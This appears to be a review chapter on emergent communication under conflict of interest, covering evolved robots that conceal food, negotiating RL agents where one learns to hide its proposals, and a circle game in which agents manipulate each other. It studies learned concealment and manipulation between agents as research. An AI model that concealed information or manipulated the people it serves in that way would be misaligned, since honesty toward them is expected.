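Two codes evolved among clones selected by group. In 12 populations the robots lit up mainly near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Either code helps a distant robot decide which red light to approach, but populations with the food code performed about 30 per cent better. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this is because robots can keep signalling while they feed, and their blue light remains visible when their bodies block the red light.

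None of these eight populations switched to the better code in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signalling or only the response would have ruined the code they had. Populations at the partial code in the parcel game were stuck in the same way.

Signalling depended on the level of selection as well as on relatedness. Where clones used the poison code, they lit up at the poison 82.3 per cent of the time under group selection and 18.3 per cent under individual selection. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat relatedness and the alignment of individual goals with the group's as separate dimensions in their review, *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, and argue that high relatedness can partly compensate for poor alignment.

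Unrelated robots selected individually tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations, yet in 17 of them they still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues called the signalling deceptive, which left open why robots would keep following it.

### Information given away by standing at the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced this attraction to robots crowding around the food. They first made every robot's light go on at random half the time, wherever the robot was. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, more lights shone near it than elsewhere. After generation 9, robots were significantly attracted to blue light, even though no robot controlled when its light went on.

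The researchers then let the use of the lights evolve among unrelated robots under individual selection. They scored information from 0 to 1 by how well the pattern of blue light around a robot predicted the direction of the food. The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16 as robots gathered at the food. But the crowding also increased competition, so robots that lit up less at the food did better. By generation 46 the score had fallen sharply, though it never reached zero in 500 generations, and the robots remained weakly attracted to blue light.

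The robots lit up less at the food than elsewhere, but so many gathered there that blue light still weakly indicated where the food was. In her thesis, Mitri therefore describes the robots as concealing information rather than deceiving.

A rough calculation shows how much crowding can matter. Suppose six robots are at the food with their lights on 12 per cent of the time, and four are elsewhere with their lights on half the time. On average, 0.72 lights are on at the food and 2 elsewhere. Because the food area covers only 2.4 per cent of the arena, it has about 14 times as much light per unit area as the rest. The lights at the food also all come from the same place, whereas the others can come from any direction.

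Mitri and colleagues also argue that as robots evolve to hide information, the selection pressure to hide it weakens. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely, so a robot that lights up at the food soon has competitors. As the light becomes less informative, robots follow it less, and lighting up at the food does a robot less harm. Mutations keep producing robots that light up there, and selection becomes too weak to remove them all.

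The behaviour of individual robots fits this account. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent lit up for more than half the time they spent there. The direct evidence for weakening selection is less convincing. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

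Another experiment cut the mutation and recombination rates by 99 per cent after generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12, but their signals did not carry significantly less information. With fewer mutations, the robots also became better at finding food, so more of them gathered there, which offset the reduction in signalling.

Mitri attributes the 4.7 per cent drop in performance to the 2.3 per cent of robots with extreme responses to blue light, whose average performance was 0.01, compared with 0.29 for robots with the best response. But these robots would lower the overall average by only about 2 per cent, roughly half of the loss. The rest would have to come from smaller losses among the other robots.

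### Reliability at five levels of relatedness

These experiments compared only unrelated robots and clones. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) added three intermediate levels of relatedness. They used groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food, and selected robots individually. They evolved 30 populations at each of the five levels.

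They defined relatedness as the probability that the robot receiving a signal is a clone of the robot sending it. To get a relatedness of 0.25, they combined three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to choose a sender and a receiver, and in 14 of them the two are clones:

(3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 56 = 0.25.

Six clones and two unrelated robots gave an average relatedness of 30/56 ≈ 0.54, and seven clones with one unrelated robot gave 42/56 = 0.75. Relatedness differs greatly between robots in the same group. At 0.75, seven robots each have six clones among their companions, while the eighth has none. Mitri and colleagues argue that only the average should matter, because robots cannot direct their signals at particular companions.

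To measure reliability, the researchers recorded what each robot's camera saw before the robot reached the food:

1. At each moment, they ranked the four quarters of the view from most to least blue light.
2. They calculated how often the food lay in the quarter ranked first, second, third and fourth.
3. They calculated the uncertainty H of these four shares and compared it with the maximum:

R = (Hₘₐₓ − H) / Hₘₐₓ

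If the food is in each quarter equally often, H is 2 bits, the maximum, and R is 0. If it is always in the brightest quarter, H is 0 and R is 1. If it is in the brightest quarter 70 per cent of the time and in each of the others 10 per cent of the time, H is 1.36 bits and R is 0.32.

R would also be 1 if the food were always in the darkest quarter, so a consistent poison signal can count as reliable. This suits a test of information, because a robot can use either pattern. But R measures only positive signalling and leaves out every moment when the robot sees no blue light. A group that rarely lit up, but did so only at the food, could score highly while giving its members little information in total. The 2009 study used the same formula but included those moments, so its score better measures total information.

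Reliability increased with relatedness (correlation 0.58). A straight line would therefore account for about a third of the variation among populations, and much of the rest must come from differences between populations with the same relatedness. Reliability also correlated with performance (0.84). Performance rose between relatedness 0 and 0.75 but was no higher among full clones than at 0.75.

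This supports the claim that agents with more common interest communicate more information, at least as a trend. It gives little support to strict proportionality, which would also require unrelated robots to reveal no information.

As a control, the researchers evolved robots that could not see blue light. Relatedness had no significant effect on these robots' performance, which suggests that it had helped the robots that could see blue light mainly through their signals.

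The same control gives a baseline for the information that robots reveal by accident, because selection does not favor hiding information in lights that no robot can see. Among unrelated robots, those that could see blue produced less reliable lights than those that could not, and they also performed worse. Conflict therefore reduced the information in the lights below this baseline.

### Why more signalling does not mean more information

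Mitri and colleagues found that counting signals, as biologists often do because reliability is hard to measure in animals, would have been misleading here. The total time robots spent with their lights on had no significant correlation with relatedness (0.10).

Robots used their lights about as much overall at each level of relatedness, but more closely related robots lit up more near the food and less near the poison and elsewhere. Populations that signalled more performed worse when the robots were unrelated (a correlation of −0.49) and better when they were clones (0.88), with no significant relation at the three levels in between. Populations with more reliable signals performed better at every level of relatedness above zero.

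When the researchers deducted 0.04 points for each moment a robot's light was on, the frequency of signalling did rise with relatedness (correlation 0.48). Counting signals may therefore work better when signalling is penalized. But researchers usually test the hypothesis with cheap talk, where signals carry no penalty and the count is a poor measure.

In animals, too, relatedness can go with either more or less signalling. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls among relatives. Biologists take both as signs of honest signalling.

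A selection experiment with bacteria also varied relatedness by degrees. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports that lower relatedness reduced the activity of a gene that helps make a signal molecule. This agrees with the robot results on the effect of conflict, but gene activity shows only how much the bacteria signal, not how informative their signals are.

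### What else relatedness changes

Relatedness affects selection on every behaviour, including how robots move and whether they make room for each other. In the 2007 study, performance differed between the four conditions even with the lights disabled. Clones selected by group did best and unrelated robots selected by group did worst. Floreano and colleagues attribute these differences to how efficiently selection worked in each condition.

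Waibel and colleagues studied other foraging robots that showed altruism without signalling. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an arena in which robots could push small tokens alone or large ones together. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which raised their own scores most, while related robots helped each other push the large ones at a cost to themselves.

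This matters for the light experiments because R depends on where robots stand as well as when they light up. If relatives pushed each other away from the food less often, for example, more lights would gather there and reliability would rise, even if the robots used their lights as before. Good signals also bring more robots to the food, which makes blue light an even better guide to it.

The changes in where robots lit up show that relatedness affected signalling itself, but they don't show how much of the rise in reliability came from the change in signalling. Researchers could measure this by replaying the evolved robots' movements with the lights going on at random. Any reliability that remained would come from the robots' positions alone.

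## Negotiating agents that stopped communicating

Unrelated robots evolved to conceal the location of food because every newcomer was a competitor. Concealment may also explain why the self-interested bargainers that Cao and colleagues trained in 2018 failed to use cheap talk effectively. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and concluded that one of the two agents did better by not communicating.

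### The rules of the game

Two agents, A and B, divide a pool of items of three types. For each game, the computer draws up to five items of each type and gives each agent a value for each type, from 0 to 10 per item. Both agents see the pool, but neither sees the other's values.

Agent A moves first. On each turn, an agent either accepts the other's last proposal, which ends the game, or makes a new one. If they agree, each agent earns the total value of the items it receives. If they run out of turns, or agree on a proposal for more items than exist, both earn nothing. The turn limit varies at random between 4 and 10, so the agents cannot plan around a known last turn.

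Suppose the pool contains four apples, two bananas and three cherries, and the agents have these values:

| | One apple | One banana | One cherry | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 8 | 1 | 3 | 43 |
| Value to B | 2 | 9 | 4 | 38 |

A game could then go like this:

1. A proposes to keep everything except one banana. This would earn A 42 and B 9.
2. B refuses and proposes to keep one apple, both bananas and all the cherries. This would earn B 32 and A 24.
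3. A proposes to keep only the four apples, which would earn A 32 and B 30.
4. B accepts.

The final deal is worth 62 in total, the maximum possible, because each item goes to the agent that values it more. The first proposal was worth 51, but A would have earned 10 more from it. Self-interested agents therefore have a common interest in reaching some deal and in trading items they value differently, but each also gains by taking more of the pool for itself. Prosocial agents both receive the total, so they have no such conflict.

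Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of agent under four conditions:

- **No channel:** neither agent sees the other's proposals. An agent can still accept one, but it doesn't know what it is accepting.
- **Visible proposals:** each agent sees what the other proposes.
- **Free messages:** the proposals stay hidden, but on each turn an agent can send up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. The symbols have no meaning at the start.
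- **Both:** the agents see the proposals and the messages.

Only the free messages are cheap talk, because a visible proposal has a fixed meaning and binds the agent that made it if the other agent accepts.

### What the agents achieved in 2018

The table gives the share of the maximum total reward that pairs of agents collected in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

| Channel | Self-interested | Prosocial |
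|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 95% |
| Visible proposals | 87% | 93% |
| Free messages | 75% | 99% |
| Both | 87% | 92% |

Self-interested pairs did better when they could see each other's proposals, but free messages did not help them. Prosocial pairs did best with free messages alone.

A pair can collect much of the maximum without exchanging any information, so some of these percentages are high even for agents that could not communicate. An agent values an item at 5 on average, while the higher of the two agents' values averages 6.8. A division that ignores the values therefore collects about 73 per cent of the maximum. Self-interested pairs with no channel, or with free messages only, barely exceeded this.

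Prosocial agents can do much better without communicating. If A keeps every type of item it values at 6 or more and leaves the rest to B, and B always accepts, the pair earns an average of 6.4 per item, or 93 per cent of the maximum. Messages can therefore add little, and the main evidence that prosocial agents benefited from cheap talk is a rise from 95 to 99 per cent.

Total reward also doesn't show how the agents divided it. According to Noukhovitch and colleagues' account of the 2018 results, B took nearly everything when the self-interested agents had no channel. With free messages, the agents divided the pool fairly evenly, but their behaviour was chaotic and never settled. The total was almost the same in both conditions, although A received far more with free messages. With visible proposals, the agents settled on an even division.

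Cao and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict facts about the negotiation, such as the agents' hidden values, from the message transcripts. If a classifier predicts a hidden value better than chance, the messages must contain information about it. This tests for positive signalling, but it cannot show that the other agent used the information. The evidence for use comes from comparing rewards with and without the channel, and the channel improved rewards only for prosocial pairs.

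Cao and colleagues took the contrast between the two kinds of agent as evidence that communication requires cooperation. They also suggested that self-interested agents might need to meet repeatedly, since their agents negotiated each game as a single encounter. Lazaridou and Baroni later cited the result as support for game-theoretic analyses of cheap talk, including Crawford and Sobel's. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that messages will carry no information when the conflict of interest is large enough, but nobody had calculated whether the conflict in this game was that large.

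### The 2021 re-run

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the four conditions with self-interested agents. With visible proposals, and with both channels, their agents also divided the pool almost evenly, although A did slightly better. With no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, but this time it was A instead of B.

They compare the silent game to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. The player who moves first has the advantage. In the silent game, B cannot tell a generous proposal from a greedy one, and it may end up with nothing if it keeps refusing. So B easily learns to accept whatever A proposes, and A learns to ask for more. Varying the number of turns at random, as Cao and colleagues had done, did not remove A's advantage.

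Visible proposals change this because B can refuse greedy ones and accept generous ones, so A risks losing the deal if it asks for too much.

The result for the free-message condition did not reproduce. In the 2018 experiment, free messages led to a fairly even division, but in the re-run A still took nearly everything, as if there were no channel. The original code was not public. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with the original researchers and spent several weeks looking for the cause of the difference, but did not find it.

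They consider their own result more plausible, because an agent that takes nearly everything without communicating has no reason to help develop a code that leads to an even split. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents learned to act in their own interest, which learning agents do not always do. The original agents might have divided the pool more evenly simply because the extra channel made their training less stable.

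An informal attempt to reproduce the 2018 work shows how much training settings can matter. ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017) used the version of the paper then under anonymous review. With both channels, self-interested pairs collected about 25 per cent of the maximum under one setting, but at least 80 per cent after the programmers reduced the bonus for varied behaviour, which keeps agents exploring. Prosocial pairs collected about 83 per cent with free messages and at least 90 per cent with no channel, the opposite order from Cao and colleagues' results. These were a few unfinished runs, so they do not refute the published figures, but they are a reason for caution about a gain of four points.

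### An agent that hid its proposals

The failure of free messages in the re-run had two possible explanations. The agents might have been unable to invent a code, or one of them might have had no interest in using it. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by making communication very easy.

They replaced the free symbols with a mask. An agent chose whether to reveal or hide the part of its proposal for each of the three types of item. For example, if A proposed to keep four apples, one banana and three cherries, the mask (1, 1, 1) would reveal all three numbers to B. The mask (1, 0, 1) would show B (4, 0, 3), and (0, 0, 0) would reveal nothing. The paper's formula applies the mask to the symbol for an agent's values, but the text consistently describes masked proposals.

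To communicate in this version, an agent only has to learn to choose three ones. It doesn't have to invent any words, and the other agent doesn't have to guess what they mean. If inventing a code had been the obstacle, the results should have resembled those from the condition with visible proposals.

The rewards stayed as they had been with free messages. A learned to hide everything, while B tended to reveal its proposals. Hiding made sense for A because revealing its proposals would have turned the game into one where it earned less. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that A had learned not to communicate, rather than that the agents had failed to learn how.

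The evidence about A is stronger than the evidence about B. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe B as trying to communicate, but its openness did not improve its reward. If revealing and hiding give B the same reward, training does little to favor either, and B may have ended up with an open mask largely by chance.

The mask also differs from cheap talk in that an agent can hide a number but cannot misstate it. The test shows that A preferred concealing its proposals to revealing them truthfully. It doesn't show whether two agents with a reason to communicate could have developed a code from arbitrary symbols in this game, which Noukhovitch and colleagues tested next.

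### A different way to end the game

If A's advantage in silence was the obstacle, removing it should allow communication to develop. Noukhovitch and colleagues removed it by changing how the game ends. In the original game, an agent could accept a proposal without knowing what it was. Under the new rule, the game ends in a deal only if an agent repeats the other's proposal from the previous turn.

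B can no longer accept a hidden proposal, because it has to name the same division itself. In the example above, there are 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 ways to divide the pool. If both agents proposed divisions at random for ten turns, two successive proposals would match in only about one game in seven. Trained agents may match more often by favouring certain divisions, but A can no longer win nearly everything just by proposing it.

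With no channel, both agents now did equally badly. With free messages, each agent's average reward was clearly higher, though their behaviour was somewhat chaotic. Because both gained, Noukhovitch and colleagues count this as communication rather than manipulation. With visible proposals, the rewards were similar to those in the original game, except that B was now slightly ahead.

The agents were still self-interested and used standard reinforcement learning. They had no extra reward for influencing each other, unlike the agents in Jaques and colleagues' social-dilemma games. Their communication is a counterexample to the claim that cheap talk emerges only when agents share a reward.

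### Gain over silence

Noukhovitch and colleagues draw a general condition from these results: agents should not be expected to learn to communicate unless both can benefit. If s is an agent's reward in silence and c is its reward when the two communicate, the condition is

c_A > s_A and c_B > s_B.

In the example, suppose that without communicating the agents settle on A's first proposal, which earns A 42 and B 9. The efficient deal would give A 32 and B 30. B would gain 21, but A would lose 10, so A has no reason to help them reach it. No other deal would benefit both, because A can earn more than 42 only by taking the whole pool, which would leave B with nothing.

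Now suppose that, as under the new rule, agents that stay silent usually fail to reach a deal and so earn close to zero. The same efficient deal would then be a large gain for both.

The agents' preferences over the items are the same under both rules. A values an apple at 8 and B values it at 2, and each agent ranks the 60 possible divisions in the same order. A measure of common interest based on these rankings, such as a version of Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's C, would therefore give both cases the same score. But the rule changes what happens when the agents don't communicate, and this can decide whether a protocol develops.

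In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of language models buy resources from a common supply for their own private projects. If a pair tried to buy more of a resource than was available, both models earned nothing. The researchers measured how compatible the models' goals were by dividing the best possible joint reward by the sum of what each model could earn with the supply to itself. They then compared pairs that could talk before buying with pairs that could not.

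| Compatibility of goals | Share of best joint reward without talk | With talk | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 45.2 |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 46.3 |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 30.4 |

Talking helped least when the goals were fully compatible, because silence did less harm there. Without talk, 61.5 per cent of rounds with fully compatible goals stayed within the supply, compared with 21.8 per cent of those with the strongest conflict. Yao and colleagues used models that already knew English, so their results show how much talk can help a pair, but not whether agents would develop a protocol from nothing. The figures are also joint rewards, which do not show whether each model gained.

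Two agents may be unable to communicate even when both would benefit from it, because a stable protocol also has to be an equilibrium. With a bias of 0.25, for example, the engineer and the finance officer would both gain from honesty, but no informative equilibrium exists.

Information can also flow when one agent does worse than it would with no messages, as the receivers did in Cai and Wang's experiment. Noukhovitch and colleagues would not call this communication because they use the word only for exchanges that benefit both sides, so their condition is partly true by definition. The masking test adds evidence that an agent able to block information will learn to do so if it would lose its advantage by sharing.

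### The case for the original reading

Cao and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than the re-run may suggest. Neither study found that free messages raised the total reward of self-interested agents in the original game. Noukhovitch and colleagues got a positive result only after changing the game, so they did not show that the original agents could have communicated under the original rules.

The change can also be described as an increase in common interest. Under the new rule, the agents earn nothing unless they name the same division, so they have to coordinate. Their preferences over the divisions do not change, but their interest in avoiding silence becomes much more similar. On this broader definition, the result fits the hypothesis that more common interest brings more communication. But a researcher who uses this definition has to measure what agents earn in silence before predicting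 whether they will communicate, and the usual scales of common interest leave that out.

The total reward under the new rule was also low. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute this to the competitiveness of the game, since both agents want every item that has any value to them, but competition cannot be the whole explanation. If every game ended in a deal, even divisions that ignored the agents' values would collect about 73 per cent of the maximum total. The actual total was well below that, so many games must have ended with no deal because the agents failed to reach the same proposal using their code. They did better with the code than with silence, but fell far short of the nearly perfect results that Cao and colleagues reported for prosocial pairs.

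Later work with another version of the game suggests that exchanging information would not have been enough for an efficient deal. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) made both agents' values public and had the agents bid for the items simultaneously, with no messages. Each bid was a number from 0 to 5, and a higher bid won a larger share of an item. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values a different one at 5 and the other at 1. If both agents bid 5 on everything, each earns 3. If each bids 5 on the item it prefers and 1 on the other, each earns 4.33. Self-interested agents trained with a standard method learned to bid high on everything, even though they already had the information that honest messages about values would have given them.

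These points support a limited version of the original claim, that self-interested agents find it much harder than prosocial ones to use cheap talk well. They do not support the claim that cooperation is necessary, because the agents under the new ending rule had separate rewards and both gained from free messages. It is unclear how much harder it is for self-interested agents, because Noukhovitch and colleagues did not train prosocial agents under the new rule. They also reported rewards for this game instead of bits, so their result cannot show how informative the messages were. Their separate experiment with adjustable conflict is better suited to measuring that.

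## A game in which the conflict can be dialled up

Noukhovitch and colleagues built a second game because the negotiation game has no single setting for how far the agents' interests conflict. In the new game, one number, the bias, sets the agents' interests anywhere from identical to completely opposed.

### Two targets on a circle

In each round, the computer picks a random point s on a circle as the sender's target. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round, always in the same direction. The sender sees its own target and sends a message, and the receiver sees only the message and chooses a point a. Each agent's loss is the distance between that point and its own target, in degrees, measured the shorter way round:

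sender's loss = d(a, s)

receiver's loss = d(a, s + b)

Suppose the bias is 60° and the sender's target is at 100°, which puts the receiver's target at 160°. If the receiver chooses 160°, it loses nothing and the sender loses 60. If it chooses 100°, it loses 60 and the sender loses nothing. At 130°, each agent loses 30. A choice of 200° is bad for both, since the sender loses 100 and the receiver loses 40.

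At a bias of 0°, the agents always have the same loss. At 180°, the distances from any point to the two targets add up to 180, so the game is constant-sum, as Noukhovitch and colleagues prove in an appendix.

The engineer's game has no such end point, because its bias can grow without limit. The circle's end point gives it a natural scale of common interest. Noukhovitch and colleagues treat b as the part of the game in which the agents' interests conflict and 180 − b as the part in which they coincide.

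### Training and results

Each agent is a small neural network trained to reduce only its own loss, which includes neither the other agent's reward nor any reward for influencing that agent. In the main version of the game, messages are discrete. The sender has a fixed list of symbols with no initial meaning, and its network gives the probability of sending each one. The sender learns by REINFORCE, the trial-and-error rule described earlier. The receiver can learn more directly, because a small shift in its chosen point changes its loss by a known amount.

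The researchers tested seven biases, from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. For each one, they tried 100 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rates, and averaged results over five training runs with different random starting points (seeds).

The main measure is the sum of the two agents' losses. If the messages carry no information, the receiver's point is unrelated to either target. Every distance from 0 to 180 is then equally likely, so each agent loses 90 on average and the sum is 180. A lower sum shows that the receiver is using information from the sender.

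With discrete messages, the sum rose with the bias, and from about 120° the agents transferred a negligible amount of information. At smaller biases they communicated using standard learning methods. This contradicts the claim that agents need something close to a shared reward, and it did not require changing the rules, as the negotiation game did. These results are also the basis for Noukhovitch and colleagues' claim that communication is proportional to cooperation.

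Because the results come from the best of 100 combinations of settings at each bias, they show what agents can learn, which may be far from what they usually learn. If 80 combinations produced a working code at 0° and only three did at 90°, the best results would not reveal that difference. Averaging over seeds guards against one lucky run, but it does not show how many other settings would have worked. The search also makes the failure at high biases more convincing, because one poor choice of settings is less likely to explain it.

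A researcher who chooses the settings with the lowest combined loss for two agents is selecting for cooperation, even though neither agent is. This problem does not arise with a single agent. A developer who controlled only the receiver might choose a learning rate that lowered the receiver's loss but raised the combined loss.

### Why the losses rise even when the information does not

The sum of the losses is a poor measure of information because its minimum depends on the bias. The receiver's point cannot be close to both targets when the targets are far apart. By the triangle inequality, the two distances add up to at least b:

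d(a, s) + d(a, s + b) ≥ b

The sum equals b only if the receiver's point lies on the shorter arc between the targets. So even if the receiver always knew the sender's exact target, the sum would be at least b, which is 60 at a bias of 60° and 120 at a bias of 120°. Without communication, the sum is 180 at every bias. The most the pair can gain by communicating is therefore 180 − b, the quantity Noukhovitch and colleagues use to measure common interest.

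This creates a risk of circular reasoning. If the sender transmitted the exact target at every bias and the receiver always picked its own target, their gain over silence would be 180 at 0°, 90 at 90° and 0 at 180°. The gain would be proportional to common interest even though the messages carried the same amount of information at every bias.

The same problem arises with a cruder code that uses a finite number of bits. Suppose the sender divides the circle into three 120° arcs and uses one symbol for each, so that every message carries 1.58 bits. The receiver responds with the point that is best for itself, which is the centre of the arc plus b. The table gives the average losses, and the last column is explained below.

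| Bias | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Sum | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 30° | 37.5 | 30 | 67.5 | 0.75 |
| 60° | 60 | 30 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 90 | 30 | 120 | 0.67 |
| 120° | 120 | 30 | 150 | 0.50 |
| 150° | 142.5 | 30 | 172.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 150 | 30 | 180 | undefined |

The sum triples even though the code is the same in every row. A graph of these sums would look like evidence that the messages become less informative as the conflict grows.

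Lowe and colleagues had already warned, more generally, that a rise in reward after adding a channel is useful but "only a coarse measure" of communication. In this game it is also uneven, because the same information raises reward less at each step up the scale.

### The share of the available gain

A fairer comparison divides the gain that the agents achieve by the largest gain possible at that bias:

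share = (180 − sum) / (180 − b)

For example, a sum of 90 at a bias of 60° is a gain of 90 out of a possible 120, so the share is 0.75. At any bias below 180°, silence gives a share of 0, and a code that always puts the receiver's point between the two targets gives a share of 1. The share is undefined at 180°, because the sum is 180 whatever the sender transmits and the formula would divide zero by zero.

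Noukhovitch and colleagues plot the summed losses without listing them, so the exact shares are unknown, but their description of the results allows a rough check. At 120° a perfect code could lower the sum from 180 to 120, and the three-symbol code in the table would lower it to 150. The trained agents transferred almost nothing at that bias, so they missed a gain that was available to them. The rising minimum therefore cannot account for all of the fall in communication between 0° and 120°.

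The evidence is much weaker at 150°. The three-symbol code lowers the sum by only 7.5 degrees, or about 4 per cent, and a two-symbol code that carries a full bit lowers it by 5 degrees. On a graph that runs from 0 to 180, a reader could easily mistake such codes for no communication. At 180° the sum provides no evidence, so any claim about information in total conflict needs another measure.

The share corrects for the rising minimum, but it does not measure bits. In the table it falls from 0.75 to 0.25 while the messages carry 1.58 bits throughout. A simple code can also reach a share of 1. At a bias of 120°, suppose the receiver chooses the point 60° past the centre of the sender's arc instead of 120° past it. That point always lies between the two targets, so the sum drops to 120 and the share is 1, even though the messages still distinguish only three arcs. At a bias of 0°, no finite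 number of symbols could achieve a share of 1, because the receiver would have to hit the target exactly.

More conflict thus makes precision less valuable to the pair. When the targets are far apart, moving the point within a wide stretch of the circle only transfers loss from one agent to the other, and a rough message is enough to place the point in that stretch.

In this game, a researcher could easily calculate the mutual information between target and message by passing evenly spaced targets through the sender's network, which gives the probability of every symbol for any target. Plotting this value for each of the seven biases would test the hypothesis directly. The summed losses could separately show whether the pair benefited from the information.

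### Communication and manipulation

The sum also doesn't show how the agents divide the gain. At 120° in the table, the three-symbol code gives a total loss of 150, which is better than silence. But the receiver loses only 30, while the sender loses 120. The sender would have lost 90 by saying nothing, so the receiver's use of its messages leaves the sender worse off.

This counts as manipulation under Noukhovitch and colleagues' test, which an exchange passes only if both agents do better than they would without communicating. On the circle, that means both losses must be below 90.

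On the circle, the receiver can manipulate the sender just as easily as the sender can manipulate the receiver. If the sender reveals its target, the receiver can use that information to choose a point far from it. People usually think of manipulation as something a speaker does to a listener, as in Cai and Wang's laboratory experiment.

Whether the same symbols pass the test depends on what the receiver does with them. At a bias of 120°, the sender has a loss of 120 with the receiver that plays for itself, but each agent has a loss of 60 with the receiver that chooses the halfway point. In both cases the messages carry 1.58 bits and the receiver's behaviour depends fully on them, so neither the bit count nor causal influence would distinguish the two.

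If the receiver always acts in its own interest, the three-symbol code benefits the sender only at biases below 90°. At 90° the sender loses as much as it would by staying silent, and beyond that it does better to hide its target. This is one reason to expect communication to fade somewhere past the middle of the scale. Communication could still benefit both agents at any bias below 180° if the receiver compromised, but a receiver that learns only from its own loss has no direct reason to do so.

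The test is a poor measure of how much information flows. As the bias rises, the receiver's preferred response becomes worse for the sender, so more of the information will count as manipulation. A researcher who excludes manipulation will find that communication declines with conflict, even if the number of bits transmitted doesn't fall.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also propose a criterion based on squared losses, which favours an even division. Suppose the receiver's point lies x degrees from the sender's target on the shorter arc between the two targets. The ordinary sum is x + (b − x) = b wherever the point lies on that arc, so it cannot tell a compromise from a complete victory for one side. The sum of squares is

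x² + (b − x)²,

which is lowest at x = b/2, the halfway point. With a bias of 60°, the halfway point gives 30² + 30² = 1,800, while either agent's own target gives 3,600.

This criterion can distinguish a fair protocol from a one-sided one, but it introduces a preference that the agents do not have. Each agent cares about its average distance in degrees. At a bias of 180°, a receiver that always chose a point 90° from both targets would score 16,200 on the sum of squares, compared with 21,600 for silence. The score improves because the losses vary less, but each agent would still lose 90 on average, as it would under silence.

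### When the message was a number

In a second version of the game, the sender transmitted a number instead of choosing from a list of symbols. Its network set the centre and spread (variance) of a normal distribution, and the sender drew the number from it. If the centre moves with the target and the spread is small, the number reveals the target precisely.

With these continuous messages, receivers learned to read the sender's target even when this was against the sender's interest. A receiver that reads the target exactly can choose its own target every time, which leaves the sender with a loss equal to the bias, b. When b is above 90°, this is worse for the sender than sending nothing.

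At 180°, only the agents' separate losses would show this. If the sender's messages revealed everything, the sender would lose 180 and the receiver 0, so the total would be 180, the same as with no communication.

In these runs, the sender had not learned to protect itself by always sending numbers from the same distribution, whatever its target. It kept conveying information although the agents had little common interest, which looks like evidence that common interest matters less than the hypothesis predicts.

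A detail of the network's design seems to explain the manipulation. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself, the manipulation largely disappeared, even though the game, the bias and the rewards were the same.

One plausible reason is that the logarithm makes it easier for the sender to hide its target with noise. To raise the variance from 1 to 1,000, a network that outputs the variance directly has to increase its output by 999, while one that outputs the natural logarithm has to increase it by only 6.9. Training changes the output in small steps, so a sender that outputs the variance directly may never add enough noise to hide its target, while one that outputs the logarithm can do so quickly. A sender with discrete symbols can hide its target even more simply, by sending the same symbol every time.

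So when messages carry information at high levels of conflict, the sender may have some reason to reveal what it knows, or it may only have failed to find a way to hide it. The evolved robots also gave away information that they could not fully hide. With the continuous messages, however, the leak came from how the researchers had set up the sender, and a small change mostly stopped it.

### A code with no resting place

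Noukhovitch and colleagues compare their results with Crawford and Sobel's model, but the parallel fails on the circle. In the engineer's game, the scale has two ends, and each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The same calculation on the circle requires each arc to be 4b longer than the one before it. But the last arc borders the first, so going once round the circle would make the first arc longer than itself. With two symbols, for example, each arc would have to be 4b longer than the other.

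The rule can hold only if b is zero. So at any bias above zero, if the receiver answers each message with a single point, as a trained network that outputs one point does, its choice carries no information in any equilibrium. Informative equilibria can exist when the receiver randomises, but they need a delicate balance. In one, the sender reveals only that its target is at one of two opposite points, and the receiver chooses between them at random. The receiver's choice then carries information, but each agent still loses 90 on average.

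The agents in the experiment nevertheless communicated at biases above zero. To see how, suppose the bias is 30° and the receiver answers A with 0° and B with 180°. The sender chooses the symbol whose answer is closer to its target, so it sends A when its target is within 90° of 0°.

1. The receiver's own targets after A are centred on 30°, so it moves its answer from 0° to 30°. It moves its answer to B from 180° to 210°.
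2. A sender with a target at 100° used to send B. It is now closer to 30° than to 210°, so it switches to A. The arc for A moves round by 30°.
3. The receiver's targets after A are now centred on 60°, so it moves its answers again.

The code never stops turning, but the symbols always carry 1 bit about the target. After the receiver moves, it loses 45 on average and the sender loses 50. After the sender catches up, the receiver loses 50 on average and the sender loses 45. Both agents therefore always do better than they would in silence, even though each keeps correcting for the other's last move.

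This agrees with the finding that the trained agents generally never converged to one policy. It also means their behaviour is more like that of the cycling populations at C = 0 than that of the engineer and the officer. Here too, pooling the messages from a full cycle would hide the information.

With a bias of 120° and the same two symbols, the agent that has just adapted loses 45 and the other loses 115. If they take equal turns, each loses 80 on average, which is less than the 90 it would lose in silence, but at every moment one of them is losing more than 90. Both agents therefore gain over time from a sequence of manipulations, and a test for mutual benefit at a single moment would miss that gain.

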